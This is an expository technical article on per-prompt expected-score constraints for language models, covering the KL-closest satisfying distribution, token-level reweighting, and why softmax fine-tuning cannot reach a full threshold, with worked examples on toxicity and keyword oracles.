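# Guaranteeing that a language model's expected constraint score meets a threshold on every input

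## The definition and its parts

An expected-score constraint requires that, for every prompt, the scores an automatic checker gives a language model's replies to that prompt average at least a chosen value. In *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024) set this constraint as a goal for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and tested it on toxic language.

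### Probabilities over outputs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the part of the reply written so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a complete output y is the product of these:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

To write a reply, a program samples one token from the model's next-token probabilities, appends it and repeats, so the same prompt can produce a different reply on every run. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its next-token probabilities, so a three-token reply with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, calls these models autoregressive and describes their basic training as predicting each token from the ones before it.

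Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers from which it computes these probabilities. In the common supervised form, each step raises the probability of an example reply. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a step taken for one prompt also changes the probabilities for others. In this way, fine-tuning on a useful task can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, even when the new data are harmless. This known problem is the starting point of *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026).

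KL divergence measures how far such a change has gone. For two output distributions a and b,

D(a‖b) = Σ a(y) · ln( a(y) / b(y) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs and the natural logarithm gives a result in nats. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. The order matters. Suppose only two outcomes exist, pass and fail, and a passes with probability 0.9 while b passes with probability 0.5. Then D(a‖b) is about 0.37 nats and D(b‖a) about 0.51. The gap between the two orders becomes extreme when b gives zero probability to something that a can produce, because D(a‖b) is then infinite.

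### The condition

With this notation the condition of Meng and colleagues is:

for every prompt x: E[C(x, y)] ≥ δ, with y ~ p(y | x).

Here p is the fine-tuned model, C is the scoring oracle and δ is the threshold.

"For every prompt" covers every possible input, a set far larger than any training or test set. The formula contains no distribution over prompts, so a string of gibberish that nobody has ever typed counts as much as the most common question. If the expected score falls below δ on a single prompt, the condition fails, however well the model does on the others.

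The expectation E is taken over the model's randomly sampled outputs, with the prompt held fixed. The expected score is the value that the average score approaches as more replies to that prompt are sampled. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, stresses that the failure probability depends on the decoding procedure as well as on the model and the prompt. Decoding settings include temperature, which sharpens or flattens the token probabilities. The condition therefore applies to a model together with its sampling settings, and changing the temperature can violate it even if the weights stay the same.

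When scores are 0 or 1, the expected score equals the satisfaction rate R(x), the total probability of all outputs that pass. Meng and colleagues work with this case and mention in a footnote that scores between 0 and 1 are also possible. With graded scores, the expected score no longer has to equal the satisfaction rate. An expected score of 0.9 may mean that every output scores 0.9, or that nine outputs in ten score 1 and the tenth scores 0.

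The user picks δ, and the same δ applies to all prompts. (Mohandas instead lets the tolerated failure rate vary by input.) At δ = 1 the constraint is hard, and every violating output must have zero probability. A δ below 1 makes the constraint soft and tolerates some violations. In learning theory, δ usually stands for a different quantity, the probability that a guarantee derived from samples fails.

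The condition does not require the model to be useful. A model that answers every prompt with the same polite sentence meets a toxicity threshold of 1 but is worthless. Meng and colleagues therefore also aim to preserve the model's abilities, and they use KL divergence for this. They write Q for the set of all distributions that satisfy the condition, and q\* for the member of Q closest to the model p. They then add a penalty to the ordinary training loss, with an adjustable weight, for the model's divergence from q\*. To find q\*, they hold p fixed and minimise D(q‖p) over Q. To train the model, they hold q\* fixed and penalise D(p‖q\*), because training was unstable when the trainable distribution was the second argument.

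The loss balances the condition against fit to the training text, so training does not enforce the condition as a requirement. The paper describes the trained model as settling somewhere between its starting point and q\*. Even with a threshold of 1, the trained model's expected constraint score can be below 1.

### The oracle

The oracle C takes a prompt and a finished output and returns a score. Some oracles are simple rules. Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, used a keyword checker. The input lists some words, and the output scores 1 if it contains all of them and 0 otherwise. Anyone can check this score by reading the text, but the requirement can still be hard for the model to meet. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, found that the word "amazing" appeared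 in roughly one in a thousand texts that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generated unprompted, so the satisfaction rate for that word starts near 0.001.

A learned oracle is a trained classifier. For toxicity, the 2024 paper used two: PerspectiveAPI, an online service that returns a toxicity score, and a classifier released with ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful and harmless statements. Because PerspectiveAPI gives a graded score, the constraint also needs a cutoff, and Meng and colleagues counted any text scoring above 0.1 as toxic. This cutoff is part of the condition, just as δ is, although it doesn't appear in the formula. With the same δ, a cutoff of 0.5 would give a much weaker constraint.

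They treat C as a black box: a training method may query it but may use no other information about it. The method therefore cannot use gradients to compute how a small change in the model would change the score, as it could if C were another layer of the network. It also cannot read C's rule and build it into the sampler. Some search algorithms work required words into a sentence as the model writes it, but Meng and colleagues observed in 2022 that these do not carry over to an attribute such as style, for which nobody can write down the rule. C also scores only finished text, so both Meng papers use an auxiliary model, a smaller network that estimates from an unfinished output the probability that the finished one will pass.

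"Black box" describes what the method may assume about the oracle. The oracle itself can be transparent, as a keyword check is. A method that treats the keyword check as a black box loses some efficiency but also works unchanged on a toxicity classifier. With black-box access, each query reveals the oracle's result for one pair of prompt and output and, without further assumptions, nothing about any other pair.

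A model that meets the condition satisfies the oracle, but whether its outputs are free of toxicity depends on how good the oracle is. Meng and colleagues list this as a limitation. They assume that a decent oracle is available and warn that a poor one may reward superficial shortcuts.

### Every prompt, most prompts, or the average prompt

Suppose a model's expected score is 1 on 99 of 100 equally likely prompts and 0 on the other. Whether the model is acceptable depends on whether the constraint applies to the average over prompts or to every prompt.

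| Constraint | Requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average, δ = 0.99 | The mean expected score over prompts is at least 0.99 | Holds |
| Chance, δ = 0.99, tolerated share 1% | The expected score is at least 0.99 on all but at most 1% of prompts | Holds |
| Per-prompt, δ = 0.99 | The expected score is at least 0.99 on each prompt | Fails |

The per-prompt constraint would fail at any threshold above 0, since every output on the last prompt violates the oracle. If the same shortfall were spread evenly, each of the 100 prompts would have an expected score of 0.99, and all three constraints would hold. The mean is the same in both cases, so an average constraint doesn't separate the two models, although a hostile user can tell them apart by finding the one bad prompt.

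The chance constraint and the average constraint do not imply each other. If 99 prompts score 0.99 and one scores 0, the chance constraint in the table holds, but the mean is 0.9801, which is below the threshold. If half the prompts score 1 and half score 0.98, the mean is exactly 0.99, but half the prompts are below the threshold. The per-prompt constraint implies both of these constraints at the same δ.

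Let Z be a nonnegative measure of how badly the model does on a random example. Entesari and Fazlyab prove that Z can have a mean of at most μ and still exceed a limit τ on a share α of examples whenever α·τ is less than μ. Their proof sets Z slightly above τ on that share and to zero everywhere else. For expected scores, take Z as the shortfall from 1. A mean score of 0.99 then allows any share of prompts below 2% to score under 0.5. By Markov's inequality, the share cannot exceed 2%, so an average constraint does limit how often the model scores badly. But over a million prompts, the same mean allows 10,000 on which the model never produces an acceptable output.

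Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) explain in *Every Sample Counts* that whether a model trained on an average constraint satisfies it on a given input depends on how hard that input is and how well the training data represent it, so violations tend to concentrate on difficult and unusual inputs. This is plausible because an average constraint enters training with a single penalty weight, shared by all examples, which stops rising once the mean is good enough. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) plots a similar weight, which rises while the model's cost is above the limit and falls once the cost drops below it. Hounie and colleagues give every training example its own weight, so an example's influence on training keeps growing while it violates the constraint, regardless of the other examples.

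Their safety constraint closely resembles the 2024 condition. It requires the probability of a given refusal to be at least some threshold for each unsafe prompt. That probability is the expected score under an oracle that gives 1 to that exact refusal text and 0 to everything else. Entesari and Fazlyab's chance constraint is less similar. It limits the share of safety examples on which the model's loss on a stored safe answer has risen by more than a set amount, and it uses no oracle or sampled outputs.

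Hounie and colleagues require their constraint to hold almost everywhere, meaning with probability one over a distribution of data, rather than on every input. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) does the same, and describes this as the limiting case of a chance constraint whose tolerated share of violations has shrunk to zero. Both exempt prompts that the distribution never produces. The 2024 condition exempts nothing, so it is strictly stronger whenever some possible prompt has probability zero. A learner who has only samples can promise only a chance constraint. The formal definition of successful learning in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) accordingly requires an almost-everywhere constraint to hold only on a set of probability at least 1 − ε, for a chosen small ε.

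### Where the formulation comes from

The idea of constraining expectations while penalising KL divergence predates large language models. In *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*, Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010) wanted to train a program to label words with their parts of speech using little or no labelled data. Since every sentence should have a verb, they required the expected number of verbs in each sentence to be at least 1, and penalised the model for its KL divergence from the set of distributions that meet this requirement. They noted that labelings without a verb can still keep some probability. For example, a model that gives a sentence two verbs half the time and none the other half meets the requirement. Requiring a verb in every labeling would have destroyed the simple structure that made their model computable, because the label for each word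 would depend on whether a verb had already occurred.

Khalifa and colleagues brought the approach to neural text generation in 2020. They set target frequencies across all of a model's texts, such as 100% about sports and 50% mentioning a female character, and looked for the distribution that meets these targets while diverging least from the original model. The targets apply to a single distribution of texts rather than to each prompt separately. Korbak later extended this work to models that respond to an input, such as a document to summarise.

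In 2022 Meng and colleagues set the target separately for each input. Most of their paper concerns the hard case, in which violating outputs get probability zero, but they also define a soft version, in which the passing outputs must have total probability exactly r. With r = 0.8, a model that already passes 95% of the time on some prompt would have to drop to 80%. That makes sense when the goal is balance, as with the target of 50% female characters, but not when the oracle detects toxicity. The 2024 paper replaced the equality with "at least δ", so where the model already clears the threshold, q\* is the model's own distribution. This change also restored the kind of one-sided bound that Ganchev and colleagues had used.

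The terminology varies between papers. Khalifa and colleagues call a constraint "pointwise" if every individual output must satisfy it, as in the sports example. Hounie and colleagues, Boero and colleagues, and Chamon and Ribeiro use the word for a constraint that must hold at every data point, whether an input or an input–output pair, rather than on average. The 2024 condition with δ = 0.9 applies to every prompt but still permits bad outputs, so it is pointwise over prompts but not over outputs. The term "per-prompt" avoids this ambiguity. "Chance constraint" is also ambiguous. Mohandas uses it for a limit on the share of bad outputs at one fixed prompt, which amounts to a soft per-prompt constraint. His R(x) is the probability of a violation, whereas the two Meng papers use R for the satisfaction rate.

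## What full and partial thresholds require of a model's outputs

At δ = 1 the condition reads like a statement about an average, but it binds every output that the model can produce. Take one prompt x and call 1 − C(x, y) the shortfall of output y. Scores never exceed 1, so no shortfall is negative. An expected score of 1 means an expected shortfall of 0:

Σ p(y | x) · (1 − C(x, y)) = 0.

A sum of nonnegative terms can be zero only if every term is zero. So for each output, either its probability or its shortfall is zero, which means every output the model could sample scores exactly 1. This holds for graded scores as well as 0-or-1 scores.

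Khalifa and colleagues rely on this step when they express the rule "every text is about sports" as a target average of 100%. A single text on another subject, however improbable, would bring the average below 100%. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) also note in a footnote to *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that a distribution has expectation 1 for a 0-or-1 constraint exactly when every output satisfies the constraint. The step depends on 1 being the highest possible score, so it fails for a count with no upper limit, such as the number of verbs that Ganchev and colleagues constrained.

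### What a partial threshold leaves open

When the oracle scores each output 0 or 1, the probability of a violation is 1 − R(x), so a threshold δ below 1 caps it at 1 − δ. At δ = 0.95, an output sampled for any prompt has at most a 5% chance of violating the constraint. The threshold doesn't limit how severe a violation can be, because the oracle gives 0 to both a mild insult and the worst text the model can write.

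With graded scores the limit is looser, and it comes from Markov's inequality, which the previous section applied to a distribution of prompts. Here it applies to the outputs for a single prompt. Outputs with a shortfall of s or more contribute at least s times their probability to the expected shortfall, and the condition holds the expected shortfall to 1 − δ. Therefore

probability that C(x, y) ≤ 1 − s is at most (1 − δ) / s.

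For δ = 0.95 and s = 0.5, the bound is 0.05 / 0.5, or 10%. A model reaches this bound if one output in ten scores 0.5 and the others score 1, since the mean is then exactly 0.95. If the low scores are slightly below 0.5 instead, their share can still be arbitrarily close to 10%. The table gives the largest share of outputs that can score at or below a given level.

| Score at or below | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 |
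|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 50% | 10% |

At δ = 0.9 every output may score 0.9, so the condition doesn't limit how often scores of 0.9 or less occur. A user who cares about one particular level is better off converting the graded score to a 0-or-1 score with a cutoff at that level. For example, requiring 95% of outputs to score above 0.5 leaves at most 5% at or below 0.5, while Markov's inequality allows up to 10% for a mean of 0.95. The drawback is that a score of 0.51 then counts as much as a score of 1.

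*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) criticises Safe RLHF, a method that trains a model on human preferences while limiting the average of a learned harm cost. The paper argues that such a limit gives no guarantee about worst-case or tail outcomes, which is true if the cost can take any real value. If a score must lie between 0 and 1, a constraint on its mean always gives a tail bound through Markov's inequality, although the table shows how weak that bound can be.

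Chittepu and colleagues instead compare whole cost distributions. Ideally, the trained model's costs would exceed any given level no more often than a reference model's do. They train with a weaker constraint, which adds up the improvements over all quantiles of the cost, counts any deterioration as zero, and requires the sum to reach a set amount. A model could therefore meet the constraint with a large gain on ordinary outputs even if the high-cost tail got worse. They acknowledge that their measure does not by itself certify that costs are lower across the whole distribution.

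### How risk adds up over many outputs

A threshold of δ = 0.99 allows a model to violate the oracle on up to 1% of its outputs for any prompt. Separate runs are independent, so at that maximum rate 100 outputs all pass with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37, and the chance of at least one violation is about 63%. That chance is about 50% after 69 outputs and nearly 100% after 1,000. A user who keeps pressing "regenerate" until the model produces a violation needs 100 attempts on average.

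A model that meets the threshold produces at least one violation in n independent outputs with probability at most 1 − δⁿ. Unlike an average constraint, the per-prompt constraint gives each output a chance of at least δ to pass on every prompt. The bound therefore also holds for n different prompts, even if an attacker picks each one after reading the previous replies.

A threshold that sounds strict can still allow many violations in a public service. Over a million outputs, δ = 0.99 allows 10,000 violations on average. To keep the chance of even one violation in those outputs below 1%, the violation rate must be about one in 100 million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe a corresponding problem in testing, where a model may give only safe replies in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of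 requests. They study each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour, and find that the largest probabilities observed grow predictably with the number of queries. Their forecasts cover up to three orders of magnitude more queries than their tests. If the oracle detects the behaviour, a per-prompt constraint caps every query's elicitation probability at 1 − δ, though further queries can still add violations.

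### The closest satisfying distribution for 0-or-1 scores

For 0-or-1 scores, a short calculation gives q\*, the distribution that meets the threshold with the least divergence D(q‖p) from the original model p.

Fix a prompt, write R for R(x), and let q be any candidate distribution. Let s be the total probability that q gives to passing outputs. Write q₊ and p₊ for the two distributions restricted to passing outputs and rescaled to sum to 1, and q₋ and p₋ for the same restriction to violating outputs. The divergence then splits into four terms:

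D(q‖p) = s · ln(s / R) + (1 − s) · ln((1 − s) / (1 − R)) + s · D(q₊‖p₊) + (1 − s) · D(q₋‖p₋).

The last two terms measure how much q rearranges probabilities within each group. They vanish if q keeps the original proportions, and nothing in the constraint prevents that. What remains depends only on s. It is zero at s = R and grows as s moves away from R. If R already meets δ, the best choice is s = R, and q\* is the original model. If R is below δ, the best choice is the smallest permitted s, which is δ itself. Hence

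q\*(y | x) = p(y | x) · δ / R(x) for outputs that pass,

q\*(y | x) = p(y | x) · (1 − δ) / (1 − R(x)) for outputs that violate.

With R = 0.8 and δ = 0.9, each passing output becomes 1.125 times as likely and each violating output half as likely. Vile and mildly rude outputs both lose half their probability, because a 0-or-1 oracle scores both as 0.

At δ = 1, violating outputs have zero probability and q\* is the original model conditioned on passing. Kim and colleagues stress that this conditioning preserves the relative probabilities of passing outputs. If "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" is 100 times as likely under the original model as the same sentence with "Africa", and both pass, the ratio under q\* is still 100. They conclude that q\* does not distort the model's knowledge over outputs that respect the constraint. But if an oracle rejects every text with an anatomical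 term, the probability of the correct answer to a medical question may drop to zero while vague or wrong answers become more likely.

The factor δ/R also limits side effects, because no set of outputs can become more than δ/R times as likely as before. At R = 0.8 and δ = 1, the factor is 1.25, so an unrelated flaw that appears in 4% of the original outputs appears in at most 5% of the new ones. For the word "amazing", R is near 0.001, so the factor is about 1,000, which is too large for the limit to be useful.

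Meng and colleagues in 2022 minimised the divergence in the other order, D(p‖q), and obtained the same two factors. (An appendix misprints their set of permitted distributions, with C = 0 where the solution needs C = 1.) For thresholds below 1, both orders have the same minimiser because D(p‖q) also splits into a pass/fail part and two parts that vanish when q keeps the original proportions. At the full threshold, however, the 2022 justification fails whenever R is below 1, because D(p‖q) is then infinite for every distribution that satisfies the constraint, and minimising it does not identify a closest one. The formula for q\* is still correct, because q\* minimises D(q‖p), the order that Khalifa and colleagues, Kim and colleagues and the 2024 paper use to define the optimum. q\* is also the limit of the solutions for δ below 1 as δ approaches 1.

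### The same distribution, one token at a time

A language model needs q\* in the form of next-token probabilities. Let h be the part of the output written so far, and let R(x, h) be the probability that the original model, continuing from h, ends with a passing output. Of all the probability that p gives to outputs beginning with h, a share R(x, h) belongs to passing outputs. Under q\* the prefix h therefore has its original probability multiplied by

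W(h) = α · R(x, h) + β · (1 − R(x, h)), with α = δ / R(x) and β = (1 − δ) / (1 − R(x)).

The probability of the next token t is the ratio of two such prefix probabilities:

q\*(t | x, h) = p(t | x, h) · W(h, t) / W(h),

where (h, t) is the prefix h with t appended. This is the 2022 formula, with δ in place of the paper's r. Meng and colleagues also proved that the token-level form is unique: a distribution over complete outputs determines all its next-token probabilities.

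The 2024 paper prints a formula that looks different. Meng and colleagues multiply each p(t | x, h) by

(δ − R(x)) · R(x, h, t) + (1 − δ) · R(x)

and rescale the results to sum to 1. To see that the two agree, write W(h, t) as β + (α − β) · R(x, h, t). Putting α − β over a common denominator gives (δ − R(x)) / (R(x)(1 − R(x))). Multiplying W(h, t) by R(x)(1 − R(x)) therefore produces exactly the 2024 expression. That multiplier is the same for every token t, so it disappears in the rescaling. At δ = 1 both versions reduce to p(t | x, h) times R(x, h, t), rescaled. Neither paper can compute R(x, h) exactly, and both estimate it with an auxiliary model.

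Suppose the original model's output starts with token A with probability 0.8 and token B with probability 0.2. The output satisfies the constraint 95% of the time after A, but only 20% of the time after B. The overall satisfaction rate is 0.8 · 0.95 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.8.

For δ = 0.9, the 2024 formula gives A a multiplier of 0.1 · 0.95 + 0.1 · 0.8 = 0.175 and B a multiplier of 0.1 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 0.8 = 0.1. Multiplying these by the original probabilities gives 0.14 for A and 0.02 for B, and rescaling makes the probability of A 0.14 / 0.16 = 0.875. The 2022 formula gives the same probability, since W is 1.09375 for A and 0.8 · 1.09375 = 0.875.

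| | Original model | q\* at δ = 0.9 | q\* at δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.95 |
| Probability of B | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| Satisfaction rate after A | 0.95 | 0.977 | 1 |
| Satisfaction rate after B | 0.2 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Overall satisfaction rate | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cost D(q\*‖p), in nats | 0 | 0.037 | 0.223 |

The KL divergence at δ = 0.9 is 0.9 · ln 1.125 + 0.1 · ln 0.5, or 0.037 nats. At δ = 1, the formula simplifies to −ln R(x), which is ln 1.25, or 0.223 nats.

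Part of the shift happens at the first token, before anything objectionable has appeared. A cruder filter could leave the choice between A and B alone and remove violating outputs only afterwards. It would also reach a satisfaction rate of 1, but A would keep its probability of 0.8, and the filter's divergence from the original model would be 0.363 nats. The excess over 0.223 is 0.140, which is exactly the filter's own divergence from q\*. This is an instance of an identity from information geometry, which Khalifa and colleagues cite from earlier work and Kim and colleagues prove for the full threshold. For any distribution q that meets the full threshold,

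D(q‖p) = D(q‖q\*) + D(q\*‖p).

Every distribution that satisfies the constraint therefore departs from the original model by the unavoidable minimum plus its own distance from q\*. Kim and colleagues illustrate the early shift with a ban on the word "malaria". Under q\*, a sentence that begins "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" becomes less likely from the start, whereas a filter that only deletes the banned word leaves that opening as likely as before.

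### Why the full threshold differs in kind

In the example, raising δ from 0.9999 to 1, the full threshold, barely increases how much q\* departs from the original model, adding less than 0.001 nats to D(q\*‖p). But two other quantities become infinite at δ = 1.

One of them is the penalty weight. Instead of a threshold, a developer can set a price λ on violations and minimise D(q‖p) plus λ times the violation probability. The solution multiplies the odds of passing by e^λ. To reach the odds δ/(1 − δ) from the original odds R/(1 − R), the price must be

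λ = ln[ δ(1 − R) / (R(1 − δ)) ].

As δ approaches 1, λ grows without limit. λ is also the slope of the KL divergence as a function of δ, so a small increase in the threshold adds about λ nats per unit of satisfaction rate. The total divergence stays finite because λ grows only logarithmically. The table continues the example with R = 0.8.

| δ | Penalty weight λ | D(q\*‖p) | D(p‖q\*) |
|---|---|---|---|
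| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.037 | 0.044 |
| 0.99 | 3.21 | 0.181 | 0.43 |
| 0.9999 | 7.82 | 0.222 | 1.34 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.223 | infinite |

No finite weight λ removes violations completely. At λ = 10, the example still has about one violation in 88,000 outputs. Khalifa and colleagues use a theorem from information geometry that handles the full threshold with an extra factor, which assigns zero probability to every output that no satisfying distribution could contain. For 0-or-1 constraints at the full threshold, this factor alone enforces the constraint, and the exponential part becomes a constant. They add that finite weights approximate the solution as closely as one likes. That suffices for their purpose of approximating a target distribution well, but the approximation still allows some violations.

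The formula for λ also shows that using the same λ for every prompt does not bring every prompt to the same threshold. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) considers the common training objective that rewards good outputs and penalizes KL divergence from the original model, and it describes a reward of 0 for success and −1 for failure as a soft constraint when the penalty is small. This corresponds to one value of λ for all prompts. With λ = 3, a prompt with an original satisfaction rate of 0.8 rises to 0.988, while a prompt that starts at 0.001 reaches only 0.02. Bringing both to δ = 0.9 would require λ = 0.81 for the first and λ = 9.10 for the second. A per-prompt threshold therefore needs a separate λ for each prompt, set according to how often the original model already satisfies the constraint.

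The reversed divergence D(p‖q\*) is the other quantity that becomes infinite. It averages ln(p/q\*) over outputs of the original model, so it measures how strongly those outputs, on average, count as evidence against q\*. Each violating output contributes ln[(1 − R)/(1 − δ)], which is ln 2 at δ = 0.9 and ln 2,000 at δ = 0.9999. At δ = 1, violating outputs have zero probability under q\*, so a single one would rule q\* out, and the divergence is infinite however rare violations are. D(q\*‖p) stays finite because q\* gives probability only to outputs that the original model can also produce.

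The difference matters for training because Meng and colleagues (2024) penalise D(p‖q\*) and set δ = 1 in all their experiments. With the exact q\*, the penalty would be infinite for any model that gives violating outputs nonzero probability, as a softmax model always does if such outputs exist. They use an estimate of q\* instead. As long as the auxiliary model's estimates stay above zero, the penalty is finite and training can proceed, but the training target is then no longer exactly the hard constraint.

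Partial thresholds can also create a conflict when one prompt extends another. In the example at δ = 0.9, q\* passes only 36% of the time after B. This is allowed because the threshold applies to the prompt as a whole, so good outputs after A compensate for bad ones after B. But suppose a user of a plain text-continuation model types the prompt followed by B. If the oracle judges the whole text, the model must now pass at least 90% of the time after B. Its probabilities after that text are the same whether the user or the model wrote the B, so no single model can match q\* for both prompts. A model can still meet the threshold on both by exceeding it on the shorter one. At δ = 1 there is no conflict, since q\* always passes after B in either case. Chat models also avoid the conflict because they mark where the user's text ends, which makes the two cases different inputs.

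### Graded scores need a different formula

With 0-or-1 scores, two factors are enough because there are only two kinds of output. When scores vary between 0 and 1, the closest satisfying distribution multiplies each output by an exponential of its score:

q\*(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp(λ C(x, y)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1 and λ is the value at which the expected score equals δ. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof for an upper limit on an expectation, and with the sign reversed it covers a lower limit. Substituting the formula into the definition of KL divergence gives, for any distribution q,

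D(q‖p) = D(q‖q\*) + λ · E_q[C] − ln Z.

Here E_q[C] is the expected score under q, which is at least δ if q meets the threshold. Since D(q‖q\*) is never negative, D(q‖p) is then at least λδ − ln Z, and only q\* attains this minimum. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states that if the original mean already meets the target, λ is zero and the distribution is unchanged. Otherwise, if the target is in the attainable range, exactly one positive λ reaches it.

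Unlike the two factors, the exponential distinguishes between outputs with different imperfect scores. Relative to a perfect output, one that scores 0 loses more probability than one that scores 0.6. When scores can fall between 0 and 1, minimising D(p‖q) under the same threshold also generally gives a different distribution from minimising D(q‖p), whereas the two give the same distribution for 0-or-1 scores.

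*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the probability of a prefix under exponential reweighting as its original probability times the average of exp(λC) over the original model's possible completions. For 0-or-1 scores, this average equals 1 + (e^λ − 1) · R(x, h), so the satisfaction rate determines it. For graded scores, the expected score is not enough to determine the average.

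Suppose the first token is U or V, each with probability 0.5. Every output after U scores 0.5, while half the outputs after V score 1 and the other half score 0, so both prefixes have an expected score of 0.5. With λ = 2, the average of exp(λC) is 2.72 after U but 4.19 after V, because some outputs after V have a perfect score and the reweighting favours them. The probability of V rises to 0.61, and the overall expected score rises from 0.5 to 0.73.

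Suppose that a developer aims for the same threshold of 0.73 but puts expected scores into the 0-or-1 formula in place of satisfaction rates. The two prefixes have the same expected score, so the probability of V stays at 0.5. Outputs after V reach a mean of 0.73, outputs after U stay at 0.5, and the overall mean is only 0.62. In general, if m is the original expected score, the 0-or-1 formula produces a fraction of the required gain equal to the variance of the scores divided by m(1 − m). That fraction is 1 only when all scores are 0 or 1. The extension to graded scores that Meng and colleagues mention in a footnote therefore needs the exponential version and an auxiliary model trained to predict something other than the expected score.

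For graded scores, the auxiliary model would have to predict the logarithm of the average of exp(λC), divided by λ. *Soft Policy Optimization* calls the equivalent quantity a "soft" value. It is close to the expected score when λ is small and approaches the best attainable score as λ grows. For the prefix V it is 0.5 near λ = 0, 0.72 at λ = 2 and 0.93 at λ = 10, while for U it is 0.5 throughout. An auxiliary model for 0-or-1 scores can be used with every threshold, because δ enters the formula separately. With graded scores, the model's target depends on λ, and therefore on both the threshold and the prompt.

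### Thresholds out of reach

All these formulas reweight outputs that the original model can already produce. If none of those outputs passes for some prompt, R(x) is zero and the factor δ/R(x) is undefined. The divergence from the original model needed to meet the full threshold, −ln R(x), grows as R(x) shrinks. It is 0.22 nats at R(x) = 0.8, 6.9 at 0.001 and 27.6 at one in a trillion, and it is infinite at zero. When R(x) is zero, no distribution at a finite divergence from the original can meet the full threshold, or any threshold above 0 on a 0-or-1 score, because even a small share of passing outputs would have to come from outside the original model's range. A different model might still meet the condition, but the formula for q\* cannot produce one.

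Khalifa and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every sequence up to a maximum length has positive probability under the original model, and that at least one distribution meets the constraints. Kim and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the model they sample from can produce at least one passing output. Softmax probabilities are positive, so this assumption holds for an ordinary model whenever a passing output exists within its length limit, but decoding settings can make it fail. For part of their 2022 experiments, Meng and colleagues sampled with top-p truncation, which discards all but the most likely tokens that together make up a set probability, 0.8 in their case. If every passing output needs a discarded token, the satisfaction rate under those settings is zero.

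With graded scores, a model can't meet a threshold higher than the best score the original model can attain on that prompt. If that score is 0.9, meeting a threshold of 0.9 requires putting all the probability on outputs that score 0.9. Many classifiers return a confidence strictly between 0 and 1. If C is that confidence, δ = 1 is impossible on every prompt, even for a model whose outputs are all harmless. A hard constraint on a learned oracle therefore needs a cutoff, like the toxicity score of 0.1 in the 2024 experiments, and the guarantee then covers only which side of the cutoff each output falls on.

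## Why fine-tuning alone cannot reach the full threshold

A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into next-token probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of token t = exp(score of t) / (sum of exp(score) over all tokens).

The softmax turns scores into probabilities using exponentials, which are always positive, so every token and every complete output has some probability. Fine-tuning changes the scores but keeps the softmax, so it can make a violating output extremely rare without removing it. Kim and colleagues point out that this limits every method based on fine-tuning alone, including PPO and DPO, two standard ways of training on human preferences. At δ = 1 every violating output must have probability zero, so a fine-tuned model fails on any prompt for which a violating output exists.

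The softmax does not prevent a model from meeting a threshold below δ = 1. Suppose an oracle rejects only replies that contain a certain token, and the model gives that token a probability of one in 100,000 at each step. About 0.5% of 500-token replies then contain the token, so the oracle accepts about 99.5% of them, which meets δ = 0.99 but not δ = 0.999.

Sampling settings can reduce a token's probability to exactly zero, which training can't do. Top-p truncation discards unlikely tokens, and a program that always picks the most likely token has only one possible output per prompt. A fine-tuned model could in principle reach an expected score of 1 under such settings. But truncation discards tokens because they are improbable, regardless of how the oracle scores them, so it keeps a violating token that is likely on some prompt. Ruling that out would mean checking every prompt.

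### Training a word away, or masking it

Kim and colleagues give the example of banning the token "bad". A developer could sample many texts from the original model, delete those that contain "bad" and fine-tune on the rest. The new model would write "bad" less often, but the softmax would still give it a nonzero probability. They also expect this training to be inefficient, because the data contain no examples of what to avoid.

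Alternatively, a program could remove "bad" from the next-token probabilities at every step and rescale the others. This masking guarantees that the token never appears. Like the cruder filter in the previous section, it also distorts the distribution, because it leaves openings that lead towards "bad" as likely as before. Masking one token also may not ban the whole word, because the model may be able to spell it with other tokens. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, can write "amazing" as a single token or as "ama" followed by "zing". A mask on the single token stops only the first spelling, while an oracle that searches the finished text would reject both.

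The distortion can be severe when the constraint requires a specific word. Kim and colleagues had Gemma-2B generate 30-token texts and forced "amazing" in as the last token if it had not already appeared. Every text then met the constraint, but the divergence of q\* from this sampler was 6.06 nats, almost the same as its divergence from the untouched model (6.07). It stayed high because texts that use the word naturally keep their original, tiny probability, and nearly all the others have "amazing" forced in at the end.

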